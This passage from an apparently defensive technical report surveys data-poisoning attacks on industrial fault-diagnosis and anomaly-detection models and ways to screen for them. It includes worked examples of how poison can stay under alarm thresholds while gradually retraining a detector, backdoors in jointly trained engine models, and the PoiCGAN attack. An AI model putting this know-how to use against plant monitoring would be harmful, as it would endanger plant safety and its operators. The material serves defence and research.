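The collapse at 1% may also overstate what a real attacker could achieve. Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random for these detectors, and SWaT records readings every second. A poisoned record could therefore come from just one second before a test record in the same attack. An attacker with a recording of last year's bearing failure would not have samples that resemble the next failure so closely.

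The experiment also favoured the detectors because Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold on clean, labelled data. The poison could therefore change the scores but not corrupt the calibration, whereas in the alarm example moving the threshold caused all the damage.

Kravchik and colleagues tested attacks that had to be much better concealed, because their detector retrained only on readings that had raised no alarm. In many of their tests on artificial signals, the attacker needed several times as much poisoned data as there was in the original training set. Compared with Ozbek's 1%, this suggests that filtering data before training can greatly increase the amount of poison an attack requires, though the two experiments used different data and detectors.

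The attacker also generally needed more poison to hide larger deviations. Larger deviations could be hidden when the false signal stayed within the range of normal values, although part of that difference came from a cap built into the detector's output. The amount of poison needed fell slightly at the very largest deviations, perhaps because the false signal had come to resemble another part of the normal cycle.

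On SWaT data, two attacks that changed a water level gradually could be hidden with only one or two poisoned sequences at the default threshold, because the detector's error on them was already small. A slowly developing fault also produces early readings close to normal, so an attacker needs little poison to hide it, and that poison is hard to see.

### Attacks on a single class

Evidence on misnaming comes mainly from image classifiers. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2022) tried to make a network misclassify one class without affecting the others. They took a network already trained on clean photographs in ten classes and retrained it briefly on a small set, half of it poisoned. They used the false label "airplane" to try to make the network misclassify trucks.

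The poisoned half contained equal numbers of images from all ten classes, and only the trucks were mislabelled, so about 5% of the retraining images had a false label. The correctly labelled images in that half were meant to keep the network's classification of the other classes from changing, which corresponds to keeping B small. Zhao and Lao also altered the truck images to strengthen the features the network recognised as a truck and weaken those it associated with an aeroplane.

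Accuracy on trucks fell by 51.14 percentage points, and no other class lost more than 5.27. When Zhao and Lao gave ordinary truck photographs the same false label, accuracy on trucks fell by only 8.01 points. Mislabelling all the poisoned images lowered accuracy on trucks by 18.42 points, but several other classes lost more, including deer, which lost 32.65.

The gap between 51 and 8 points is good evidence that resemblance matters. The network scored the altered images as more truck-like than real trucks, which gave each false label a larger effect. The gap is weaker evidence about whether people would notice the poisoning, since anyone comparing the images with their labels would have seen trucks labelled as aeroplanes. Zhao and Lao rely on earlier research that found many automatic filters for poisoned data easy to bypass.

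The 8-point result also qualifies the earlier count of 21 relabelled windows, which applies to a model that fits its training file closely. Zhao and Lao instead retrained a finished network in small steps, and what it had already learned about trucks outweighed most of the false labels. A contractor who lightly adapts a trusted base model each spring may get similar protection against simple mislabelling, but a plant that trains from scratch on its own archive would not.

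On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Zhao and Lao mixed 100 poisoned images with 1,000 clean ones and cut accuracy on the chosen class by 62 percentage points. Accuracy on the other classes was harder to preserve than in the ten-class test. A diagnosis model with 20 faults is closer to the ten-class test in number of classes, so a careful attacker might target one fault with little effect on the diagnosis of the others.

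Simple mislabelling can do more damage when several sites train a model together. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) had dishonest participants send updates based on mislabelled data. Even a small percentage of such participants substantially reduced accuracy and recall, with large losses only in the classes under attack.

### How many records an attack needs

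Success rates can vary widely between targets, even when the average is high. Xu and colleagues ran clean-label attacks on 100 photographs of aeroplanes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of nine other classes. They altered 1% of the training images and ran each of the 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, with 58.67% of the attacks succeeding in all eight trials and 17.44% succeeding in less than 40% of them.

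Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models to find out which images were vulnerable, and recorded how often each model classified the images correctly during training. They then attacked the aeroplane images that the clean models had recognised most and least consistently. The attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the most consistently recognised images and 93.83% on the least. Part of this gap may be artificial, because clean models already misclassify some difficult images. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and false class from a later comparison for that reason.

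The pattern matches the critical case at 7.4. Adding 25 poisoned records could make the model misdiagnose that case, although none could make it misdiagnose a case at 10. Early faults are usually borderline cases, which are easy to poison.

The difference grew when the attacker poisoned fewer images. In the attacks on photographs of dogs, poisoning 1% of the training images succeeded at least 96% of the time on both kinds of image. At 0.1%, or 50 images out of 50,000, it succeeded about 26% of the time on the consistently recognised dogs and 66% on the others.

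A finished model's confidence is a poor guide to which samples are vulnerable. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of aeroplanes that a clean model identified with more than 99% confidence on average. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the group that models had recognised consistently during training and 91% of the time on the less consistent group. An engineer looking for vulnerable fault records would therefore have to train several clean models and track how their answers change during training.

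Even that may not work with a small archive. Consistency no longer predicted vulnerability reliably on a dataset with only 500 images per class, and Xu and colleagues suspect the models had too few examples to learn from. Many plants have far fewer than 500 records of a serious fault.

Xu and colleagues also estimate the minimum amount of poison needed without running an attack. They find the smallest single step in the clean model's parameters that produces the desired wrong answer, then use an earlier theorem to calculate a lower bound on the poison needed for training to settle on those parameters. For the easiest and hardest false classes they examined, the average lower bound ranged from about 0.04% to 0.34% of the training data.

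A plant should not treat such a figure as a safe level of contamination, because it applies to one set of altered parameters, and a different set might give the same wrong answer with less poison. For dogs and horses, the figure was even higher for the false class that attackers found easier to produce. The figure is more useful for ranking targets than for setting a limit.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Bhargava and Clifton (2019) estimate the smallest number of poisoned records that would hide an anomaly from a one-class support vector machine, a detector that draws a boundary around normal data. They compare this estimate with the number actually needed on standard test data. They see the estimate as a step in risk analysis because it helps show whether a detector would still be useful under attack.

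Each of these clean-label attacks targets one known image. The next bearing failure will not exactly repeat the last, so a poisoner has to cover a range of readings and would probably need more records than the image experiments suggest. But the fault's rarity helps the attacker, because the poison competes with only 40 true examples rather than the 5,000 photographs per class in the ten-class image set.

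### Bearings, turbines and nuclear plant

Researchers have published few figures on poisoned machinery models. The jet-engine results from Mitra and colleagues involve a backdoor, and Chen and Yan altered live signals in their bearing experiments. It is therefore hard to estimate how many mislabelled vibration records would hide a worn bearing in a typical plant, or how much gas data an attacker would need to falsify to hide a failing transformer.

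*Multi-Fault Diagnosis Of Industrial Rotating Machines Using Data-Driven Approach* (2022), a review of two decades of research, lists poisoning among the four attacks on machine learning with the most industrial impact.

Chae, Kim and Koo (2024), of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, assessed the threats to a diagnosis module that the institute is developing to support nuclear plant operators. They considered poisoning, evasion, and attempts to extract the model or information about its data, and compared the importance of different plant data to identify the risks.

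*Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examines models that predict wind turbine faults 30 minutes ahead while an attacker injects false data. This is evasion rather than poisoning, unless the false values also end up in a training archive.

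## Screening records and model updates before training

A false record cannot affect a model until somebody trains the model on it, so a team can still stop it after the data is exported. The team should hold the exported file in a separate area and check it there. It should start with the checks that take the least effort, which compare the file with outside evidence such as signatures, invoices and the laws of physics. Statistical tests should come later, because they compare each record with the rest of a file that may contain other false records, and they flag more genuine records by mistake. The team should quarantine anything a check flags and record the reason, since later evidence may clear it.

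### Origin and repairs

The team first checks provenance, the documented origin of each record. Software recomputes the hash of each exported file, compares it with the value signed on the day of export, and then matches the records to the historian by sensor and timestamp. Counting records also helps, because a vibration sensor that reports once a minute produces 1,440 records a day, and a day with 1,500 has 60 extra records to explain.

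Once signing is in place, these checks take little time. They catch edits made after signing, extra records, and genuine readings copied from another date, but not values that were already false when the historian stored them. They also do little for old data, because a signature proves only that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. A plant that starts signing this year still has most of its recorded bearing failures in an unsigned archive.

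The next check compares the fault labels with the repair records. A period labelled "worn bearing" should have a work order and a replacement part, and every bearing replacement should follow a period labelled as faulty. If the stores ledger shows a new bearing for pump 3 on 9 March, but the archive shows only normal running in the weeks before, somebody has either forgotten a label or removed one. The team can keep those weeks out of the normal data without knowing which happened.

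This check is the best defence against a falsified maintenance log, and the work it takes depends on the number of repairs. A station with 30 repairs a year needs 30 comparisons, even if each sensor produces half a million records. The check misses faults that nobody repaired and poisoned records with correct labels. It also leaves the start of each fault uncertain, because a work order gives the date of the repair, not when the vibration began to rise. This matters because early faults are often the easiest to poison.

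### Agreement between sensors

The readings in the earlier reservoir example had to satisfy a mass balance. For a tank with surface area A, the change in level ΔL over a short time Δt should satisfy

A × ΔL = (inflow − outflow) × Δt

That reservoir's level should rise by half a metre an hour, or about 0.69 millimetres every five seconds. If the archive shows a steady level, the records disagree by 0.69 millimetres for each five-second interval. A tolerance for normal sensor noise determines whether this discrepancy counts as a violation.

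In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) turned such rules into a check that data must pass before training, and tested it on industrial datasets. Their software learned the rules from attack-free recordings. Some rules were mass balances for tanks, and others linked a running pump or open valve to its usual flow. They set each rule's tolerance at 1.5 times the mismatch exceeded by only 0.1% of clean readings. The check rejected a batch if more than 1% of its rows broke a rule.

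The check accepted all 25 genuine portions of data from SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. The worst of these had violations in 0.51% of its rows, so a limit of 0.5% would have rejected some genuine data. On SWaT and BATADAL, the check rejected every fabricated batch in which the sensor readings were inconsistent with one another, even when each signal looked realistic on its own.

Real attack recordings were harder to detect. The check covered 12 of the 35 attacks in SWaT with five rules and 20 with nine, and those 20 included 82% of the attack rows. However, Nijsse and colleagues loosened the rule-finding settings after the five rules had missed a ten-hour attack, so the nine-rule result is partly fitted to the test data.

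Coverage also depends on the plant's meters. WADI has unmetered consumption, so the software found no reliable tank balances and covered only 3 of 14 attacks. On a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine, the software found almost no usable rules, and every batch passed. Operators can check for this problem in advance by running the rule-finding step on their plant's clean records and counting the rules it produces.

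The 25 honest portions all came from normal operation, but genuine faults break these rules too. A leak upsets the mass balance, and a worn impeller delivers less than the usual flow. A plant that rejected every violation would throw away its leak records. If an archive contains faults, staff should check the maintenance log for an explanation when a record breaks a rule.

The check also misses physically consistent poisoned data. Sequences spliced together from genuine recordings broke rules in at most 0.36% of rows, because only the joins were wrong. Nijsse and colleagues point out that catching these sequences requires proof of where the data came from.

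### Outlier and neighbour tests

An outlier test flags records that lie far from the rest. A neighbour test compares each record with the ones most similar to it and flags the record if most of them have a different label. Suppose the archive holds 40 windows from failing bearings, and an attacker mislabels one as "normal". Its nearest neighbours are still labelled "worn bearing", so the test flags it. But if the attacker has added 60 similar windows labelled "blocked strainer", many of the genuine windows will have mostly mislabelled neighbours, and the test will flag those genuine windows instead.

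Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared several filters on a set of 50,000 photographs, 500 of which contained clean-label poison. A neighbour test discarded between 205 and 406 images on average, depending on the attack, and found between 19 and 219 of the poisoned ones. This cut the attack's success rate to 20% or less. A method that drops isolated examples during training did about as well at stopping one kind of attack, but it discarded roughly 40% of the photographs and found fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. Because a filter can stop an attack while discarding a lot of good data, comparing filters requires both the attack success rate and the amount of good data lost.

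For models that predict a number, such as a pump's current or an engine's remaining life, the equivalent test measures how far each recorded value is from the model's prediction. One older method, TRIM, repeatedly keeps the records with the smallest errors and refits the model to them. It has to be given the number of poisoned records, which a real plant's operators would not know.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) presents BayesClean, a filter that needs neither that number nor a trusted set. It fits a linear model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for each record. Suppose the model predicts 40 amperes with a standard deviation of 2, and the limits are two and three standard deviations. The filter keeps a record of 43, sends one of 45 for inspection and discards one of 52. In their experiments,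 Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also discarded records between the two limits.

The standard deviation is calculated from the data, so it grows when poison makes the data more scattered. This helps protect genuine records when so much of the file is poisoned that the fitted line has moved away from them. It also calls for some caution, because a growing standard deviation hid the fault in the earlier alarm example.

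Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the BayesClean filter on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household appliances, none of it industrial. BayesClean beat most other filters once poison exceeded roughly 20 to 30% of the data, including when the poison looked ordinary. When the poison looked most ordinary, most of the older filters left the model performing worse than it did with no filter. All the filters protected neural networks less well than linear models.

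These attacks aimed to increase the model's average error. Hiding one rare fault can take far less poisoned data, perhaps 60 windows in 100,000, and nobody has shown that BayesClean helps in that case. BayesClean's strongest results would be more relevant to a plant where one flaw lets an attacker falsify many identical sensors.

A language model can also compare labels with readings. In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini motion data from phones and smartwatches with false activity labels, such as "jogging" for walking. GPT-4 and Gemini detected every false label when given one correct example of each activity, and GPT-3.5 did so when given a few examples.

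However, every sample in the test was poisoned, so the experiment does not measure the false alarm rate. A program that labelled every sample "poisoned" would have had the same detection score. A nearest-neighbour model trained on about 41,000 samples per activity also recovered nearly all the correct labels.

The language models needed far fewer examples and produced explanations for their answers, which could help a reviewer. But the plant would have to send its readings to an outside company or run a model itself. Before relying on a model, an engineer should test it on verified records of normal operation and real faults, and count how many it wrongly labels as poisoned.

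An attacker who knows how a filter works can often shape records to pass it, usually by accepting a weaker attack or using more poisoned records. Passing any one test is therefore limited evidence that a file is safe.

### When a genuine fault looks like poison

Many filters flag records as possible poison when they are rare and differ from normal running. Records of a failing bearing have both features, so a stricter filter removes more of them from the training data, even though they are the most important records for training a diagnosis model.

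Suppose an archive of 10,000 records contains 100 poisoned records and 50 genuine records of a rare fault. A filter flags 90% of the poisoned records, 60% of the rare-fault records and 1% of the rest.

| | In the archive | Flagged | Left if the team deletes everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Genuine rare fault | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Everything else | 9,850 | about 99 | about 9,751 |
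| Total | 10,000 | about 219 | about 9,781 |

Deleting the flagged records removes 2.2% of the archive but 60% of the examples of the rare fault, and 10 poisoned records remain.

The deletion might still be worthwhile. Suppose all the poison resembles this fault and carries the same false label. Before filtering, 100 of the 150 similar records (67%) have the false label, and a flexible classifier would probably learn it. After filtering, 10 of the remaining 30 (33%) have it, so the classifier should usually identify the fault correctly, although it has only 20 genuine examples to learn from.

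Suppose the poison is better disguised and the filter catches only 30% of it. That leaves 70 false records and 20 genuine ones, so filtering raises the false share to 78%. Filtering lowers the false share only if it removes a larger proportion of the poison than of the genuine fault records. A plant seldom has known poison to measure the first proportion, but it can measure the second by running the filter on verified fault records, and it should do so before deleting anything.

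A strict filter does less harm to a detector trained only on normal operation, because fault records don't belong in its training file. The filter is likely to remove records of unusual but healthy periods, such as start-ups. If it does, the detector may raise a false alarm at the next start-up.

Human review can recover the genuine records that the filter flagged. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 219 flagged records would take about 36.5 hours, or roughly one person's working week. A perfect reviewer would restore the 30 rare-fault records and the 99 other genuine records, and reject the 90 poisoned ones. The 10 poisoned records that the filter missed would still enter the training data.

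Real reviewers may do much worse if they see only the record. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. At that rate, a reviewer would put about 77 of the 90 poisoned records back into the training data. The reviewer therefore needs the work order, the parts invoice or a reading from a second instrument, as well as the vibration plot.

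A single failure can produce many fault records, so reviewers can save time by checking them as a group. The 50 rare-fault records might come from only three bearing failures, so a reviewer could decide on all 50 by checking three repairs.

### Comparison with a trusted reference set

A trusted reference set is a small set of records whose origin and labels someone has verified, and which the team stores where ordinary data flows can't reach them. At the pumping station, it could include windows from bearing failures documented by both an invoice and a handheld measurement, along with verified windows of normal running and of each of the other faults.

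Many published methods need a large reference set. One method that Han and colleagues review uses 20% of the training data by default, or 10,000 images in their benchmark. A large set takes more work to verify and is more likely to contain a mistake. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which five such methods failed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of them perform worse than chance.

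SAGE works with 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two that an investigator has confirmed as poisoned. Han and colleagues first train a neural network on a separate collection of photographs, so that it gives similar images similar features. They then compare every unverified image with the 22. Each verified image gets a weight of exp(τ × s), where s is its similarity to the unverified image and τ controls how much the closest matches count. The estimated probability of poison is

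(total weight of the verified poisoned images) / (total weight of all verified images)

and SAGE removes the image if this is at least 0.5.

If τ = 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones, the poisoned examples have a total weight of 2 × e⁹, or about 16,206, and the clean ones 20 × e⁶, or about 8,069. The estimate is 16,206 / 24,275 = 0.67, so the method removes the image. If the image's similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.8, the estimate would be 0.42 and the method would keep it. The method doesn't fit any parameters to the 22 images, so it avoids the overfitting that would harm a classifier trained on so few.

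On the 50,000 photographs, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It discarded 1.5 to 2.0% of the data, and 35 to 51% of the discarded images were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15 to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% after SAGE screened the data. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

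The choice of clean examples mattered a great deal. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed between about 1,500 and 2,200 clean images. This suggests that a plant's reference set should include every fault the model has to recognise, especially the rare ones. Without clean examples of a fault, the filter has nothing to match genuine records of that fault against.

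Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on everyday photographs and say that other kinds of data would need a separate evaluation. A plant would also need a suitable feature network, perhaps trained on vibration data from other machines, and at least one confirmed poisoned record, which few plants have before their first incident. SAGE therefore looks more useful for finding the remaining poisoned records once an investigator has found some.

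### Measuring each record's influence

The check that needs the most computation measures how each record affects the model. In its simplest form, an engineer removes one record, retrains the model, and measures the change in error on the trusted reference set. If the error falls, the record was making the model less accurate.

Unlike an outlier test, influence can separate poison from rare faults. Both may affect the model strongly, but in opposite directions. Removing a genuine bearing failure from the training data should make the model worse on the verified bearing failures, and removing a mislabelled one should make it better.

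Poison is harder to find this way when there are many false records. In the earlier classifier example, 25 false records moved the boundary between a minor and a critical fault from 7 to 7.6, so the model misdiagnosed a critical case at 7.4. Removing one false record moves the boundary only to about 7.58, and the diagnosis stays wrong. The engineer would have to remove ten to correct it. A test that counts wrong diagnoses would therefore miss every false record if the engineer removed them one at a time. A test that measures how close the model is to the right answer would show a small improvement for each, but in a neural network, the randomness of training could hide it.

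Retraining once per record is also impractical for a large archive, so published methods use approximations. One method, DUTI, looks for the training records that most influence the error on a small trusted set. In the comparison by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, it generally performed well but did poorly on the house-price data. It also depends on what the trusted set contains. If the set has no bearing failures, removing poison aimed at bearings will not noticeably change the error.

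A team with limited time should run influence tests on the records that earlier checks flagged and on all records of its most critical faults. A plant that retrains continually can't repeat this work for every update, so it also needs automatic gates.

### Joint training and robust aggregation

In joint training, also called federated learning, the coordinator receives only model updates, so it cannot screen a dishonest partner's records, but it can choose how to combine the updates.

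Robust aggregation combines updates with a rule, such as the median, that limits the effect of extreme values. Suppose three sites propose to raise one of the model's parameters by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The mean and the median are both 1.2. If the third site is dishonest and sends 9.0 instead, the mean rises to 3.73, but the median stays at 1.2. The method works only while most sites are honest, since two dishonest sites sending 9.0 would make the median 9.0.

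Now suppose the third site is honest and sends 9.0 because it is the only one whose pumps suffer from cavitation, the formation of damaging vapour bubbles. The median still drops the 9.0, so the shared model learns nothing about cavitation. The coordinator can't tell from the numbers alone whether the site is honest.

The jet-engine study by Mitra and colleagues shows how much honest operators can differ. Two of its four operators had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. When each operator trained alone, the typical error in predicted remaining life was 17.92 flight cycles. Averaging their model updates did not reduce the error (17.95), but training one model on their pooled data reduced it to 13.77.

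Most of the benefit returned, and the error fell to 15.02, when all four shared the early layers of the network and each kept its own final layers. On the engines with two types of fault, the F1 for identifying the fault was 0.898, compared with 0.727 in a run with plain averaging. But the private layers gave no protection against the failure-hiding backdoor, because the poison acted on the shared layers.

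Mitra and colleagues then compared ways of combining the updates and averaged their results over five runs. One method, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

| Way of combining updates | Error with honest operators (cycles) | Backdoor success with one dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.59 | 94.9% |
| Median | 16.72 | 49.8% |
| Krum | 18.65 | 6.4% |

Krum gave by far the best protection, but when all operators were honest, its error was no lower than that of operators training alone. The median barely reduced accuracy but stopped only about half of the attacks. Using Krum for the shared layers and keeping the final layers private reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.8% with a small loss of accuracy. With only four operators, each of these results depends heavily on how similar the honest operators are.

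The median performed less well on the water data. Nijsse and colleagues divided the SWaT recording of normal operation among ten simulated sites and had three of them send poisoned updates. Under plain averaging, recall for the attacks that the poison was meant to hide fell by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points, but overall F1 did not fall. The median accepted every poisoned update, and recall still fell by 4.2 to 6.2 points. FLTrust, which compares each update with one trained on clean data held by the server, limited the loss to between 1.4 and 2.0 points. All ten sites used data from the same plant, so real utilities would differ more from one another and might be harder to protect.

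Their physical consistency check can help here because it examines the data behind the update. Using the nine SWaT rules, which the attacker knew, the check prevented an average of 78% of the recall loss from replayed attack data across five ways of combining updates. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 57% to 97%.

A site can take the check without revealing its readings by sending a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and discloses nothing else. Producing one took 12 seconds on a laptop chip, and the server verified it in under a third of a second. A serious gap in the present version is that nothing ties the update to the data in the proof, so a dishonest site could prove that one batch is sound and train on another. A site that trains on honest data and then tampers with the update also passes the check, so the coordinator needs robust aggregation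 as well.

Fang and colleagues argue in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) that the familiar aggregation rules are good enough with some reinforcement. In their method, the server generates synthetic updates, adds them to those it has received, and then applies an ordinary median or trimmed mean (an average taken after dropping the extremes).

### What PoiCGAN means for defenders

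*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack on jointly trained models that classify industrial images. The attack is designed to make the shared model mistake one chosen class for another while keeping the dishonest sites' updates close to the honest ones. Liu and colleagues tested it on images of steel surface defects, power-line equipment faults and material textures, with 20 sites, 40% of them dishonest.

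Without a defence, the attack succeeded on an average of 83.97% of the images in the chosen class across the three datasets. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives this figure as the improvement over earlier attacks, which was between 15.57 and 30.8 percentage points.) Liu and colleagues then tried one defence on each dataset.

| Images | Defence | PoiCGAN success | Simple label-flipping success |
|---|---|---|---|
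| Power-line faults | FLAME | 56.5% | 8.7% |
| Steel defects | RLR | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Textures | Krum | 75.0% | 15.0% |

A defence that stops crude label-flipping can therefore fail badly against an attack designed to produce ordinary-looking updates. Krum stopped nearly all the backdoor attempts in the engine study, but it let this attack through three times out of four. A coordinator shouldn't treat a good result against one attack as proof of general protection.

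The conditions favoured the attacker, because eight dishonest sites out of 20 is a lot for a group of utilities that know each other. The attack weakened as the share of dishonest sites fell. The power-line test set contained only 146 images, so the percentages from it are imprecise. The attack was also easier to notice than the similarity of the updates suggests. On the steel images with the defence running, overall accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 94.4% for a clean model, a drop most coordinators would notice.

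PoiCGAN makes the model misclassify ordinary, unaltered images of the chosen defect, so a coordinator could detect the attack by testing the shared model after every round on a small set of verified images. If the set held 20 images of each defect, an attack with a 67% success rate would cause about 13 errors on the 20 images of the chosen defect. The coordinator would still need other methods to find a backdoor.

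## Retraining safely on data from a running plant

A diagnosis model learns how a plant behaved when its training data was recorded. Over time, impellers wear, fitters recalibrate sensors and demand changes with the seasons, so normal readings move away from what the model learned. This gradual, non-malicious change is called concept drift. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier research on two recordings from the same testbed, in which drift made a detector trained on the older recording useless until the researchers retrained it on newer data.

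Online retraining means updating a model regularly with new data from the running plant. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) separates passive methods, which adapt the model continuously, from active ones, which wait until a test detects a change. Both use new sensor readings as training data, so anyone who can falsify a sensor's readings can influence the next model without access to the historian. Ozbek and colleagues point out that tests of online retraining do not fully show how contamination affects a fixed training file.

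### How small changes add up

A simple safeguard is to retrain only on readings that raised no alarm. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) treats this rule as reasonable for a plant, because drift is gradual and retraining is meant to keep up with it. But the rule checks each reading against the latest model, which earlier retraining may already have shifted.

In the earlier pump example, the model predicts 40 amperes at a flow of 200, a faulty pump draws 52, and the detection threshold is 5 amperes. Suppose an attacker raises the reported current by 1% a month, and each new model learns only from the latest month's data. Each month's readings are within about half an ampere of what the model in use predicts, so none raises an alarm.

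| Month | Predicted current (amperes) | Change since the start | Error for a faulty reading of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 0% | 12.0 |
| 6 | 42.5 | 6.2% | 9.5 |
| 12 | 45.1 | 12.7% | 6.9 |
| 17 | 47.4 | 18.4% | 4.6 |
| 24 | 50.8 | 27.0% | 1.2 |

From month 17, the detector no longer raises an alarm for the fault. The 1% monthly shift compounds to 27% over two years (1.01²⁴ ≈ 1.27).

The attacker has to falsify the sensor continuously, because from month 12 a true reading of 40 would raise an alarm. A flexible model trained on old and new data together may learn to accept both values, in which case the attacker could pause without raising an alarm.

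The same thing can happen without an attacker. If the pump is wearing out and really draws 1% more current each month, the detector learns to treat the wear as normal. Precautions against gradual poisoning therefore also protect a plant from slow faults, which makes them easier to justify.

### The founding experiments

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai published the founding study of this kind of attack in 2021, and Demetrio joined them for a longer version in 2022. Their detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs short sequences of readings from a few sensors. It raises an alarm only if the reconstruction error stays above a threshold for a whole detection window, so that a brief spike does not cause a false alarm. The attacker knows the model and controls one sensor.

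They tested two ways of choosing the false readings. One moves the readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that raise no alarm. The other calculates how changes to these readings would alter the retrained model, and makes the changes that bring the model closer to accepting the attack.

The experiments used artificial wave signals and then three water datasets, SWaT, BATADAL and WADI. With input windows of two readings, the stepwise method hid all ten selected water attacks, using one to eleven poison sequences for each. A poison sequence is a stretch of false readings that covers at least one normal cycle of the signal. Each model covered only three or four sensors, although SWaT alone has 51 recorded variables.

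Recorded data cannot show how a plant reacts to a false reading, so Kravchik and colleagues also ran the stepwise attack on a live simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. In each of four scenarios, the attacker misreported one flow for two to three hours to force a safety shutdown. The table compares the number of alerts during the attack with and without earlier poisoning.

| Scenario | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poison sequences |
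|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts in scenario 2 came immediately before the shutdown, too late to help an operator. This result is the strongest evidence that gradual poisoning can work on a plant whose controllers respond, and the attack needed few sequences.

### Where the attacks failed

The controllers made the attack much harder because they moved valves in response to each batch of poison, which changed how the plant responded to the next. In one scenario, shutdowns became more frequent after four poison sequences, and smaller false readings were enough to cause them. An attacker could therefore shut the plant down before poisoning the detector enough for it to miss the attack. Unexplained valve movements or near-shutdowns in the weeks before a retraining are worth investigating.

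Kravchik and colleagues dealt with this by training a model to predict when the plant would shut down, using between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases for each scenario. An attacker couldn't run that many trials on a working plant without being noticed, so they would need a good simulator.

Some attacks failed even on recorded data. When the researchers halved the detection threshold on SWaT, neither method could hide a slow fall in a tank's reported level from detectors with windows of ten or more readings. The calculated method was too erratic to use in the live simulation.

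Kravchik and colleagues prepared poison against an autoencoder in 70 different settings and then used it on a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signal. The convolutional network still detected the attack in all 70. However, some of that poison had also failed on the autoencoder, and the convolutional network's error on the attack still fell by a similar amount. An unusual model therefore gives a plant some protection against an attacker who guesses the wrong model type, but more poison might overcome it.

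Changing only the training algorithm gave much less protection. In the paper's table of results, poison succeeded against the original algorithm in 16 of 30 settings, and it also worked against two alternatives in 13 and 9 of those 16. (The text gives the totals as 32 of 60, which makes the poison look only half as transferable.)

### From robustness to success

The first conclusion from this line of research was more reassuring. In their February 2020 preprint, Kravchik and Shabtai reported that the detector resisted all ten relevant SWaT attacks at full strength. They could hide weaker versions of four, but adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the fourth. The later versions of the preprint emphasized the attack's success.

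The experiments also changed. The preprint used attacks as recorded in SWaT, including one with a reported tank level far above any in the training data. The later versions dropped three of the ten attacks and recreated the others by altering normal recordings. Each false reading in the recreated attacks differed from the true value by at most the width of the normal range, and smaller deviations are usually easier to hide.

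This history weakens the case for extra sensors as a defence. In the preprint, poisoning could not hide two of the attacks once the model covered four particular sensors, but in the later versions it hid both from a model with the same four. More sensors should still make the attacker's job harder, since more readings have to agree, but a plant should not rely on them alone.

The versions do agree that attacks on artificial signals often needed large amounts of poison, which Kravchik and colleagues count as a degree of natural robustness. In the preprint, the amount needed also grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. Retraining on two years of history is therefore safer than retraining on the latest month, although the model will follow real drift more slowly.

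### Thresholds, windows and paired detectors

The easiest defence is to lower the detection threshold, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. On SWaT, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the number of poison sequences needed and made many attacks fail. Kravchik and colleagues found that it could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, so their default was four times as high as it needed to be. A plant can find its own limit by lowering the threshold on verified normal data until false alarms appear, though noisier plants will have less room to lower it.

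Longer input windows usually help too. To hide one SWaT attack that misreported a tank level, the stepwise method needed 2 poison sequences when the detector read 2 measurements at a time, and 19 when it read 30. The average F1 across all SWaT attacks fell only slightly, from 0.846 with a window of 1 measurement to 0.824 with a window of 40.

Longer windows do not help consistently, however. On recorded Tennessee Eastman signals, one poison sequence was usually enough at a window length of 12, while the attacker often needed more at a length of 2. Poison designed for short windows also tended to work on detectors with longer ones when it was added to the training set all at once, without an alarm check at each step. An engineer should therefore test several lengths on the plant's own data instead of choosing the longest.

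Two detectors ran side by side, one with a window of 2 readings and the other with a window of 22, and an alarm from either one counted. The table shows how many poison sequences the stepwise method needed on artificial signals for attacks that moved the reading by 40% and 50% of its normal range.

| Detector | 40% attack | 50% attack |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Window of 22 | 3 | 5 |
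| Both together | 12 | 62 |

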